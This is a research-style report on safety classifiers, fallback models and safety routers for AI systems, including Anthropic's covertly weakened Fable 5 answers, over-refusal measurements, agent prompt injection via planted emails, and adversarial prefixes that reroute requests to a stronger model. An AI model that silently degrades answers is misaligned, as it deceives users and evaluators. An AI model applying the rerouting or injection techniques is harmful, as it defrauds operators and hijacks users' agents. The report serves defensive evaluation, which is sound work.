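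Safety tests also need to account for fallback. In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, but the testers had set the system to block flagged requests without falling back to another model. A customer with fallback turned on would have received answers to those requests from Opus 4.8, which might have made some progress. Evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets testers run Fable 5 with fallback models, to measure what a user could achieve with the whole system, or without them, to isolate what gets through to Fable.

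#### Verified access

A classifier often cannot tell a defender from an attacker, because both may send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it. A classifier can tell them apart with information about the sender, but not with more training on the wording of requests.

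Both companies therefore place fewer restrictions on approved users. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity and lets businesses request access for a whole team. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Organisations approved through them can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For approved users, the classifiers matter less, and safety depends more on whether the company approves the right people and whether those people keep their accounts secure.

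### How many fallbacks are correct

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 0.1% of requests are in scope, meaning that they fall into a category the developer wants to restrict. The classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For 100,000 requests:

- 100 are in scope, and the classifier catches 95 of them.
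- 99,900 are out of scope, and the classifier flags 999 of them.

Of the 1,094 fallbacks, only 95 are correct, or about 9%. In symbols, if π is the share of requests in scope, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of fallbacks that are correct = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

When harmful requests are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines what share of switches are mistakes. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct switches from 8.7% to 49%, while catching every in-scope request would raise it only to 9.1%.

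A classifier can be worth using even if most of its fallbacks are mistaken. At the invented costs used above, the 95 correct fallbacks prevent $95,000 of damage, while the 999 mistaken ones cost users about $200. But nobody has a reliable figure for the damage, and the mistaken fallbacks affect users unevenly. Security professionals and biologists get most of them, while someone who only drafts letters may never see one.

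Many of the correct fallbacks also involve well-meaning users. A toxicologist's question can be in scope because of its subject, so the classifier works as designed when it flags the question, even though the user means no harm. The 9% is therefore an upper limit on the share of switched requests from people planning misuse, and the true share could be far lower.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate depends on session length. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests, each independently, a session of five requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. For an agent that makes 50 requests, the chance is about 39%. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain subjects, so some long sessions would have many and most would have none.

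#### Wider and narrower safety margins

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers flag some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. In cybersecurity, it sorts requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. It intends to allow benign uses, such as debugging. It expects to allow many low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin.

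The company widened some margins and narrowed others over the summer. After the Amazon report, it trained a new cyber classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 had handed over almost all biology questions to another model, including everyday ones about symptoms and test results. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the number of biology requests handed over fell by about 85%.

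If the new classifier mostly flags a subset of what the old one flagged, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary under Anthropic's revised rules. At most about 15% were for requests that Anthropic still wants to restrict, which is not far from the 9% in the invented example. But the old rules deliberately restricted nearly all of biology, so the many unnecessary fallbacks reflected the policy as well as classifier errors.

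The 85% reduction does not show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. In the example, it would leave 164 fallbacks. If the classifier still caught 95 of the 100 in-scope requests, 58% of those fallbacks would be correct. But the same 164 fallbacks could include only 60 of the in-scope requests, in which case 40 would reach the stronger model instead of five.

### Missed harmful requests

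Anthropic's biology announcement gives no miss rate. The company verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but that phrase could describe a classifier that catches 99% of such requests or one that catches 80%. Miss rates for each type of biological request, measured before and after the update, would show how many more requests, if any, the classifier misses as a result of the reduction in false alarms.

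There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders to find weaknesses. In over 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. One external partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. Government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new cyber safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

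These results suggest that the cyber classifiers catch most straightforward misuse, but they do not establish a miss rate either. A result of zero is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The 99% figure for the new classifier applies to one technique its developers already knew. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

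Misses are also much harder to find than false alarms. In the example, five of the 98,906 requests that the classifier did not flag are in scope, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 of them, on average, to find one. Users complain about false alarms, and Anthropic asks them to, but someone who gets dangerous help because of a miss has no reason to report it. A developer that adjusts its classifier mainly in response to feedback will therefore tend to make it too lenient. Partly to counter this, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so it can look for new kinds of attack, including ones spread over many requests.

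### Judging accounts as well as requests

Developers can also combine evidence from several requests. Suppose that one account in 1,000 sends only in-scope requests, the others send none, and the error rates are the same as before. If the errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds that an account sends in-scope requests by 0.95/0.01 = 95. The probability is therefore 9% after one flag and 90% after two.

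However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A security engineer whose ordinary work resembles an attack will repeatedly trigger the same false alarm. Ten flags may then be little stronger evidence than one, but the engineer will look more suspicious the more they work.

OpenAI initially applied its checks for GPT-5.3-Codex to whole accounts. Affected developers could regain access to the model by joining the Trusted Access programme. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

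With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a different arrangement for requests about cybersecurity or biology, in which an additional automated check can delay the answer and then release or withhold it. OpenAI says that if an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily apply to everything it sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, even on unrelated subjects. The company planned to share this status between Codex and ChatGPT, so activity in one could slow responses in the other.

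During a check, the user may see an option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use the additional check. The user decides whether to switch, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models without telling the user.

### Telling users about a switch

ChatGPT's safety routing drew complaints in 2025 because it switched models without notifying users. Some users identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The Decoder reports that one user concluded from a technical review that the system often sent that model harmless emotional or personal messages, along with questions about the assistant's persona or awareness. Critics found this patronising and objected that it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting adults.

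Turley compared the switching to ChatGPT's existing practice of sending harder questions to a reasoning model, and added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." Asking helps only users who already suspect a switch. The question is also a new message, which the router handles separately, so the reply may name a different model from the one that wrote the earlier answer. A notice that a message has triggered a safety system could upset somebody in distress, but a label that names the model without giving a reason would avoid most of that risk.

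OpenAI was more open about GPT-5.3-Codex, but when it published its guidance, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line tool displayed rerouting notices yet. The company expected to add them elsewhere within days. Developers could also see in their request logs which model had answered.

#### Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic told Fable 5's users from the start about switches to another model for cybersecurity and biology, but it hid a third restriction. When the system detected work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, it deliberately weakened Fable's answers. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the 319-page system card stated that this restriction was "not visible to the user" and would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell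 users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the wording Goldman quotes from the card suggests that Fable itself answered with reduced effectiveness.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the loss of access would harm medical research that depends on AI development.

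Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company kept the restriction itself, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing models and national security concerns, such as foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their AI chips.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which includes the main argument for secrecy. Visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. A person looking for a weakness can learn from each notice whether an attempt has worked. A developer may respond by widening the safety margin, which produces more false positives, and Anthropic warned that users might see more of them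 as it refined the safeguards. A hidden safeguard reveals less, so it can be narrower and affect fewer legitimate users.

But secrecy also makes each remaining false alarm more harmful. A researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may abandon a sound idea or build on faulty code, whereas one who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another model or appeal. Researchers who don't know an answer was weakened won't report it, so Anthropic loses complaints that would help it correct the classifier. A rate of 0.03% is only 300 requests in a million, but users working in the field cannot tell which of their answers are affected, so they have reason to doubt all of them.

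Hidden weakening also undermines outside evaluation. A group testing how well Fable 5 can carry out AI research, an ability that matters for judging its risks, might have measured the weakened answers and concluded that the model was less capable than it was. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, as they do when an intermediary substitutes one model for another, and only the developer has complete records. The developer also had a commercial interest in the result, because its competitors were among the people affected.

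Developers can make probing harder while still telling users about a switch, for example by keeping the classifier's exact boundary confidential or watching for accounts that repeatedly test it. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, frontier language-model development and reasoning extraction, where the company reports the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Refusals about cybersecurity remain free unless the model has already started to answer.

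At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a refused request of 2,000 tokens costs 1.6 cents, so 10,000 attempts would cost $160. That charge alone is unlikely to stop a well-funded attacker. Legitimate users also sometimes pay for mistaken refusals, which can outnumber correct ones even at a low false-positive rate when restricted requests are rare.

Willison welcomed the move to visible switching but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether. The restriction still applies to Fable 5.2, and Anthropic has extended it to Opus 5.5.

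## Choosing the safest model for each request, and testing whether it works

A fallback sends every flagged request in a category to a model that the developer chose in advance. A safety router would instead choose a model for each request. One model may refuse to help with malware but be easy to manipulate into writing fake news, while another has the opposite weakness. A router that could predict which model would refuse a given harmful request might be safer than either model alone.

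### Whether models fail on different requests

As with accuracy, routing can improve safety only if the models fail on different requests. If every other model also fails on the requests that the safest model fails on, even a perfect router is no safer than using the safest model for everything.

Attacks on agents come close to this case. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), other models failed, on average, 82.5% of the tasks on which planted instructions hijacked GPT-5. They failed 39.1% of the tasks on which DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, was hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a difference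 that large, it is hard for routing to improve on always using the most robust model.

Plainly worded harmful requests show a similar pattern. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a Stanford web page, analyses the answers of 81 models to 400 such requests using the formula

P(safe answer) = σ(θ − *z*),

where θ is a model's overall safety, *z* is the difficulty of a request and σ is the sigmoid function. The formula has no term for a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Even so, given one safe and one harmful answer that were not used to fit it, it ranks the safe one higher about 92% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how safe they are overall.

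Routing has more potential to help against jailbreaks. Bhatti and Vaddina analysed a version of HarmBench with 16 attack methods and found that particular combinations of model and attack explained about 19% of the variation in results, compared with the 6% or 7% expected by chance.

### SCRouter

*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SCRouter, a router that decides how much security matters for each request. It picks from 144 combinations of 12 open models and 12 token budgets, which limit the length of the answer.

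SCRouter first passes the request's embedding to a small classifier, the probe, which estimates *w*, the probability that the request is security-related. Separate predictors then estimate the usefulness *U* and the security *S* of the answer that each option would produce. SCRouter combines them as

*Q* = (1 − *w*)*U* + *wS*

and picks the option with the highest value of (1 − μ)*Q* − μ*C*. Here *C* is the predicted cost, and the operator sets μ between 0 and 1 according to how much cost matters.

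Suppose a large general model has a predicted usefulness of 0.85 and security of 0.50, while a small model trained for security work has 0.40 and 0.90. If the router ignores cost, a request with *w* = 0.1 scores 0.815 on the large model and 0.45 on the small one, so the router sends it to the large model. With *w* = 0.9, the scores are 0.535 and 0.85, so it sends the request to the small one. The choice changes when *w* is about 0.53.

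The token budget matters because a safe reply to a harmful request is often a short refusal. One model in the pool, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had its best security score with a budget of only 120 tokens. Its usefulness score at that length was 40.5%, and it rose to 79.4% with about 4,000 tokens. Each prediction also allows for the chance that an answer will be cut off. If π is the probability that the answer finishes within the budget, the predicted quality is

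π*F* + (1 − π)*T*,

where *F* is the quality of a finished answer and *T* that of a truncated one. A truncated answer is rarely useful, but it may still be safe.

#### What SCRouter achieved

The researchers built a benchmark of 38,869 questions and collected a scored answer to each one under all 144 options. About half the questions are ordinary tasks, and the other 18,987 cover nine categories of security, which the researchers define broadly. Only 7,000 of the security questions are harmful requests, cyber risks or prompt injections. Nearly 4,000 others require a moral judgement or a prediction of a person's income and are scored on correctness, so a high security score does not necessarily mean a low harm rate.

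Each router's score was the share of the gap between random choice and the oracle that the router closed, averaged over a range of costs. A score of zero means the router did no better than random choice, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Router | Familiar sources: all | Familiar sources: security | New sources: all | New sources: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter, large encoder | 60.9% | 72.0% | 48.1% | 47.3% |
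| SCRouter, medium encoder | 60.5% | 70.9% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| SCRouter, small encoder | 59.9% | 66.6% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| R2-Router | 48.0% | 39.1% | 15.6% | 0.3% |
| RADAR (linear) | 39.2% | 27.4% | 27.7% | 19.9% |
| CARROT-KNN | 42.1% | 38.8% | 23.7% | 1.2% |

R2-Router, the best of the older routers on familiar sources, chooses among the same 144 options and uses the same encoder as the largest SCRouter. SCRouter scored 32.9 points higher on security questions but only 3.5 points higher on ordinary ones. This advantage seems to come mainly from predicting usefulness and security separately. When the researchers merged the two predictors, the overall score fell by 11.0 points on familiar sources and 10.8 on new ones. Replacing the probe's estimate with a fixed weight lowered the score by about 7 points on both.

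All the routers did worse on new sources. The large SCRouter's security score fell from 72.0% to 47.3%, largely because the probe misclassified many of the security questions. It correctly classified 99.6% of those from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from new ones. SCRouter treated the misclassified questions much like ordinary ones, so it gave too little weight to security when routing them.

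### Testing on unfamiliar kinds of request

Bhatti and Vaddina, of the company Quantiphi, examined how to evaluate a router like this. Their main data come from *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a project started at Stanford to test many models on the same safety benchmarks. They used 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two language models had judged each answer, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did.

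The router in the study uses the words of a request to predict how likely each model is to give a harmful answer. The researchers tested it by splitting the requests in two ways. A random split puts requests from every category in both the training and the test data. A held-out-category split keeps whole categories out of the training data, so a router might be trained on requests about cybercrime and misinformation and then tested on requests about chemical weapons.

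They compared the router with two baselines, each a single model used for every request. The hindsight baseline is the model that was least harmful on the test requests, and the advance baseline is the one that was least harmful on the training requests. The table gives harm rates with held-out categories. For the smaller pools, these rates are averages over many random selections of models.

| Models to choose from | Hindsight baseline | Advance baseline | Router |
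|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With two models, the router does 3.6 points worse than the hindsight baseline and 0.7 points better than the advance baseline. Whether it looks like a failure or a small success therefore depends on when the researcher picks the comparison model.

With 44 models, no router could beat the hindsight baseline, because the baseline's harm rate was zero. The researchers tested five groups of requests in turn and picked the hindsight model separately for each group. In every group, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers. Because this baseline could change models between groups, it was already doing some routing, with knowledge of the test results. When the researchers instead picked one hindsight model for all the test requests, its advantage over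 the advance baseline was smaller but still 2.2 to 8.4 points.

#### Why the split matters

The difference between the two baselines is the advantage of hindsight. In a direct comparison, this difference was 0.3 to 3.0 points with random splits and 4.5 to 11.3 points with held-out categories, and it increased with the number of models.

In the two-model case, the difference comes from how often the choice is wrong and how much safer the other model is when that happens. With a random split, the model that was safer in training was the wrong choice in about 6% of cases, and the other model was then about 4 points safer. The average loss is 0.06 × 4, or roughly a quarter of a point. With held-out categories, the choice was wrong in 21% of cases and the other model was then 20 points safer on average, for a loss of 0.21 × 20, or about 4 points. A model that is safest on cybercrime and misinformation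 may not be safest on chemical weapons.

In general, the expected advantage of hindsight is the sum of two parts. The first is optimism, the effect of the winner's curse on the hindsight baseline. The second is regret, the extra harm from having chosen the wrong model in advance. For *k* models, *m* training requests and *n* test requests, Bhatti and Vaddina prove that

- optimism ≤ √(ln *k* / 2*n*)
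- regret ≤ √(ln *k* / 2*m*) + 2Δ

where Δ is the largest change in any model's true harm rate between the training and test requests. More data shrinks both square roots but does nothing to Δ, which is zero only if no model's harm rate changes. These are upper limits, so they explain how a change of category can increase the loss but do not predict its size.

A safety router should be tested on held-out categories because operators need it most for requests they did not foresee. People who want harmful answers also look for subjects and wordings that existing defences handle badly. With random splits, the router can learn which models are safe in each category, and it then beats even the hindsight baseline, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. An operator can reasonably rely on the random-split result if it can show that its future requests will come from the same categories in similar proportions.

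Studies of attack detectors have found the same weakness in random splits. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026), a classifier scored 100% on a random split but 75.5% when three types of attack were missing from its training data. In the random split, 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Adding 24 examples of two missing types raised accuracy on a related subset from 66.7% to 96.5%, so a detector may recover quickly once its developer has seen a new attack.

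Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out entire datasets instead of attack types. With ordinary testing, a classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 91.2% on datasets it had never seen. Many datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

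#### The router that stopped routing

Even the 0.7-point gain over the advance baseline owes little to choosing a model for each request. The study's router gives model *i* the score

λ*p*ᵢ(*x*) + (1 − λ)*p̄*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the predicted chance that it answers request *x* harmfully and *p̄*ᵢ is its average over all requests. The model with the lowest score gets the request. With λ = 1 the router relies fully on its prediction for the request, and with λ = 0 it always picks the same model.

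The researchers tuned λ by holding out categories within the training data, which nearly always set it to zero. With two models, the tuned router used both within a test group in only 0.5% of cases, and with larger pools it never used more than one. With random splits, it used several models in 59% to 100% of cases. Nearly all of its gain on new categories therefore came from picking a single model slightly better, using predicted harm instead of the harm counted in training. The median gain was exactly zero.

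A better router might do more than this simple one, which ranked harmful answers above safe ones 65% of the time on new categories. Replacing its word counts with an 8-billion-parameter text encoder raised this to 69%. In simulations with 44 models, a router needed about 68% to beat the advance baseline, but the researchers did not build a router with the larger encoder to check.

#### How general the result is

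The advantage of hindsight was much smaller on other data. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the two-model comparison on seven safety datasets, some of which share models or prompts. On HELM's harmful requests, the difference between the baselines was 4.5 points with held-out categories and 0.3 with random splits. On AIR-Bench, which has 87 models and 5,694 prompts, the differences were 0.5 and 0.02 points, although the researchers had predicted at least 2. Only three of the seven datasets passed the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

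The HELM result also depends heavily on one category and on the judge. Without the 100 copyright requests, the difference between the two kinds of split falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. With all 44 models and held-out categories, the advantage of hindsight is 11.3 points if an answer counts as harmful when either judge flags it, but 1.2 points if only the GPT judge counts. The direction was the same under each judge for pools of two, three and five models. The study is good evidence that a hindsight baseline can mislead when requests change, but it doesn't establish by how much in general.

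### Agents meet the attack after the router has chosen

A router that reads only the user's request cannot detect an attack that arrives later. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails. The request looks harmless, and the router picks a model on that basis. The agent then opens the inbox, where one email contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to a stranger, but the choice of model is already fixed.

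Bhatti and Vaddina estimated the most a router could gain by choosing the safest model for each request. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which tool results contain malicious instructions. They gave a hypothetical router the outcome of every model's complete run and let it pick the best model for each task before work began. It reduced harm by at most 1.05 points compared with the best single model in hindsight. In a pool of five configurations, it gained 1.8 points over a baseline chosen in advance. A real router would gain less because it would have to predict these outcomes from the request.

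The two-point limit applies to these data and may not hold for agents in general. One configuration, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already had a harm rate of 0.21%, which left almost no room for improvement. The main comparison also covers only one family of attacks, because few of the models had been tested on the others. The researchers acknowledge they had no suitable data on agents with different weaknesses, where safety routing would be most useful.

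For GPT-4o, an older model, defences made a much larger difference than the router could. Its harm rate on one family of attacks fell from 47.7% without a defence to 6.8% with the strongest defence tested. An operator choosing among agents should therefore compare combinations of models and defences instead of models alone.

A router could also choose again after each tool result, when the attack has become visible. AgentDojo's records are not enough to test how well that works, because each one contains a complete run by a single model. A model that takes over partway through a task might act differently from either model's recorded run, so a test would need to restart tasks from the middle.

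### Refusing harmless requests

A router that selects models only to minimise harm may favour models that refuse too much. Researchers measure this over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. Kaiyom and colleagues give the example "How can I kill a docker process?", a routine question about stopping a program.

Bhatti and Vaddina report that, of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused such requests at 1.62 times the median rate. It came 37th when they ranked the models from least to most over-refusal. The ranking is uncertain because HELM's two judges agreed on only one of the five best models by this measure. Still, over-refusal is easy to overlook in a study that reports only harm.

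Suppose the median model refuses 10% of harmless requests that look dangerous, and the lowest-harm model refuses 16.2%. If a router sends 1,000 suspicious requests to the lowest-harm model and 900 of them are harmless, users get about 56 more mistaken refusals than they would from the median model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many harmful answers the switch prevents among the other 100 requests and how serious those answers would have been.

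SCRouter takes usefulness into account, but its benchmark has no set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The benchmark's ordinary questions test knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and similar skills. On new sources, the probe still mistook 13.3% of ordinary questions for security-related ones. At that error rate, if one request in 1,000 is security-related, over 99% of the requests the probe flags would be ordinary. For these requests, SCRouter would choose a model and a length limit mainly for security, and some users would get a short or unhelpful answer to an innocent question.

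### Whether the criticism applies to SCRouter

SCRouter's main test is closer to a random split than to a held-out-category split. The researchers used 70% of the questions for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They kept questions built from the same template in the same part, which prevents the kind of overlap between near-identical training and test questions found in Akhi's random split. But they also spread every security category across all three parts, so the router was trained on examples of every category in the test. Its scores on familiar sources are therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle new kinds of risk.

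The test on new sources is harder, but it covers the same nine categories. For example, harmful requests came from a dataset called SALAD-Bench in training and from HarmBench in the test. The test therefore measures how well the router handles new wording and new ways of collecting questions, but not new kinds of risk.

A third test comes closer to what Bhatti and Vaddina recommend. The researchers left out each of 15 training sources in turn, and the three versions of SCRouter closed 50.5% to 54.9% of the gap on average, compared with 34.7% for RADAR, the best of the older routers. The test apparently withheld each security category once, since the six ordinary datasets and nine security categories add up to 15. The result is encouraging, but the published average mixes security with ordinary questions and could hide a category where the router did badly.

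The choice of baseline is a more serious gap. Zhang and colleagues compared SCRouter with other routers, random choice and the oracle, but reported no comparison with a single fixed model, whether chosen in hindsight or in advance. Their results therefore do not show whether SCRouter beats using one good model for every request. Leaving out this comparison also meant that they did not make the mistake that *False Floors* criticises.

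A high score on their scale does not show that the router beats the best fixed option. Suppose random choice scores 50, the best fixed option 80 and the oracle 95. A router that scores 77 has closed 60% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, but it is still worse than the fixed option. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because its options include very small models and budgets of only ten tokens. The researchers note that the best fixed option scores well below the oracle in every category, which shows that a router could improve on it but not that SCRouter does.

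Other limits affect how far the results apply to commercial products. The 12 models have between 0.8 and 70 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may differ less from one another in security or share more of their weaknesses. All the tests used single text messages, so any attack was already in the text that the router read. The results therefore don't cover the agent problem. The researchers describe SCRouter as a way to manage cost and "not a safety guarantee".

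A useful next test would compare SCRouter with a fixed rule that uses one option for requests the probe classifies as security-related and another for everything else, with both options chosen using the training data. One candidate for the security-related requests is Foundation-Sec-8B, which ranked first of the 12 models for security but ninth for usefulness. The benchmark already scores every question under all 144 options, so the comparison would need no new model answers. If the rule did nearly as well as SCRouter on withheld categories, most of SCRouter's benefit would come from recognising risky requests, and an operator could get that benefit with a classifier and a fixed fallback.

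## Inputs crafted to change the route

The tests described so far assume that nobody words a request to influence the router. A rerouting attack is an input crafted to change the router's choice of model. In January 2025, Shafran and colleagues defined the property that such an attack breaks, which they call control-plane integrity. In a computer network, the control plane decides where traffic goes. The researchers use the term for any software that decides which language models handle an input. That software has integrity if users' inputs cannot subvert the operator's policy on which model to use.

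### A policy as a test on the record

In this definition, a policy is a test that the system's record either passes or fails. The record lists each request *j* and the model *i*ⱼ that handled it. If the operator wants at most a share ε of *q* requests to go to the strong model, the record passes when

(1/*q*) Σⱼ I(*i*ⱼ = strong) ≤ ε,

where I is 1 if the strong model handled the request and 0 if it did not. An attack succeeds if it makes the test fail.

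Suppose ε is 50% and 48% of honest requests go to the strong model. With 1,000 honest requests, 480 go there and the record passes the test. If one user sends 100 of the 1,000 and gets all of them to the strong model, the total rises to 432 + 100 = 532 and the test fails. If the user sends only ten, all routed to the strong model, the total is about 485 and the record still passes. An operator who wants to rule that out needs a policy that applies to each user separately. The test can also fail without an attack, because a badly calibrated threshold can send too many honest requests to the strong model.

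An attacker who can send anything could run up the operator's bill by asking hard questions, which a properly working router would send to the strong model. The experiments below concern a harder task, in which the attacker starts with particular questions and has to alter them so that the route changes but the answers stay good.

An ordinary adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model give the wrong output, such as a picture of a cat with a few altered pixels that a classifier labels as a dog. A rerouting attack misleads the router in a similar way, but the attacker usually wants the strong model to answer as if nothing had been added. Making the strong model more robust therefore doesn't help the operator, because the attack is more useful to the attacker when the model ignores the added text and answers well.

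### What attackers want

An attacker may want to raise the operator's costs, get the strong model at the weak model's price, lower the quality of other people's answers, or reach a model with weaker safeguards.

Shafran and colleagues describe the second aim as arbitrage. At the invented prices used earlier, $0.02 a request for the strong model and $0.002 for the weak one, a router that splits requests evenly costs the operator an average of $0.011 a request. If the application charges customers $0.014 a request, the operator earns an average of $0.003 on each. A customer who makes the router send every request to the strong model pays $0.014 for a request that would cost $0.02 directly, saving $0.006 each time.

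Over 100,000 requests, the customer saves $600, and the operator loses $600 instead of earning $300. If such customers sent more than a third of all requests, the operator would lose money overall. The customer benefits only if the added text doesn't make the answers worse and the strong model is noticeably better at their questions.

Zhang and colleagues typically assume that attacks to raise costs or lower quality come from a middleman who intercepts other people's requests and adds text to them. Somebody in that position could also read the requests or replace the answers, which might harm the victim more than a change of route. Arbitrage is the more practical threat because customers alter only their own requests, so they need no such access.

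### What attackers know

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the router. Besides Shafran and colleagues' work, the main tests come from Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, and Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*. Between them, they cover attackers who have:

- a full copy of the router, including its learned weights
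- the score that the router gives to any text
- a different router, on which they can prepare an attack in the hope that it carries over
- only the name of the model that answered each request
- no information about the router at all

Papers don't always describe an attacker's knowledge in the same way. Shafran and colleagues say the attacker in their main attack has full knowledge of the router, but Zhang and colleagues classify the same attack as partial-knowledge because it uses only the router's scores.

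It is realistic to assume that an attacker knows which model answered. Tang and colleagues checked four commercial services, including OpenRouter, Not Diamond and Microsoft's router, and found that all four publish a list of their available models and name the one they selected. Customers need this information to check their bills, but an attacker can also use it to see whether an attempt has worked.

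### One prefix for every question

Shafran and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM designs on questions from MT-Bench, MMLU and GSM8K, with thresholds meant to send half of each set to the strong model. For each router, they generated ten prefixes, short strings of meaningless text, and put the same prefix in front of every question. Generating a prefix took about half an hour on average for the slowest router and less than ten minutes for the others.

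The table gives the average percentage of weak-model questions that moved to the strong model.

| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| BERT classifier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 73 | 95 | 94 |

No question moved from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker could add the prefix to every question without first finding out where each would go. At the lowest rate, 73%, the strong model's share of the MT-Bench questions rose from 57% to 88%. With a separate prefix for each question, the rates were between 96% and 100%.

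The prefixes did little harm to the answers. Some responses mentioned the jumbled text but still answered the question, and very few were refusals. Where the strong model had a clear advantage, the answers improved. In the main tests, the strong model was Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 57% of the GSM8K problems, and the weak model was a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B, which solved 33%. The attack raised the routed system's GSM8K score from 44–50% to 63–67%. That is higher than the strong model's own score, so the change of model can't fully explain the gain. The 100 sampled problems may have been easier than the full set. On MMLU, where the two models scored 66% and 64%, the attack made little difference.

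In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, GSM8K scores rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, a large gain for a customer engaged in arbitrage.

#### Transfer to other routers

Prefixes made for one router also worked on the others, though less reliably. Across all combinations of routers and benchmarks, the average share of weak-model questions that moved fell from 94% to 70%. On MMLU, the share averaged 57% and ranged from 16% to 82% depending on the pair of routers. About 1% of questions moved the wrong way. Placing the operator's formatting instructions between the prefix and the question, instead of before both, lowered the MMLU average from 57% to 49%.

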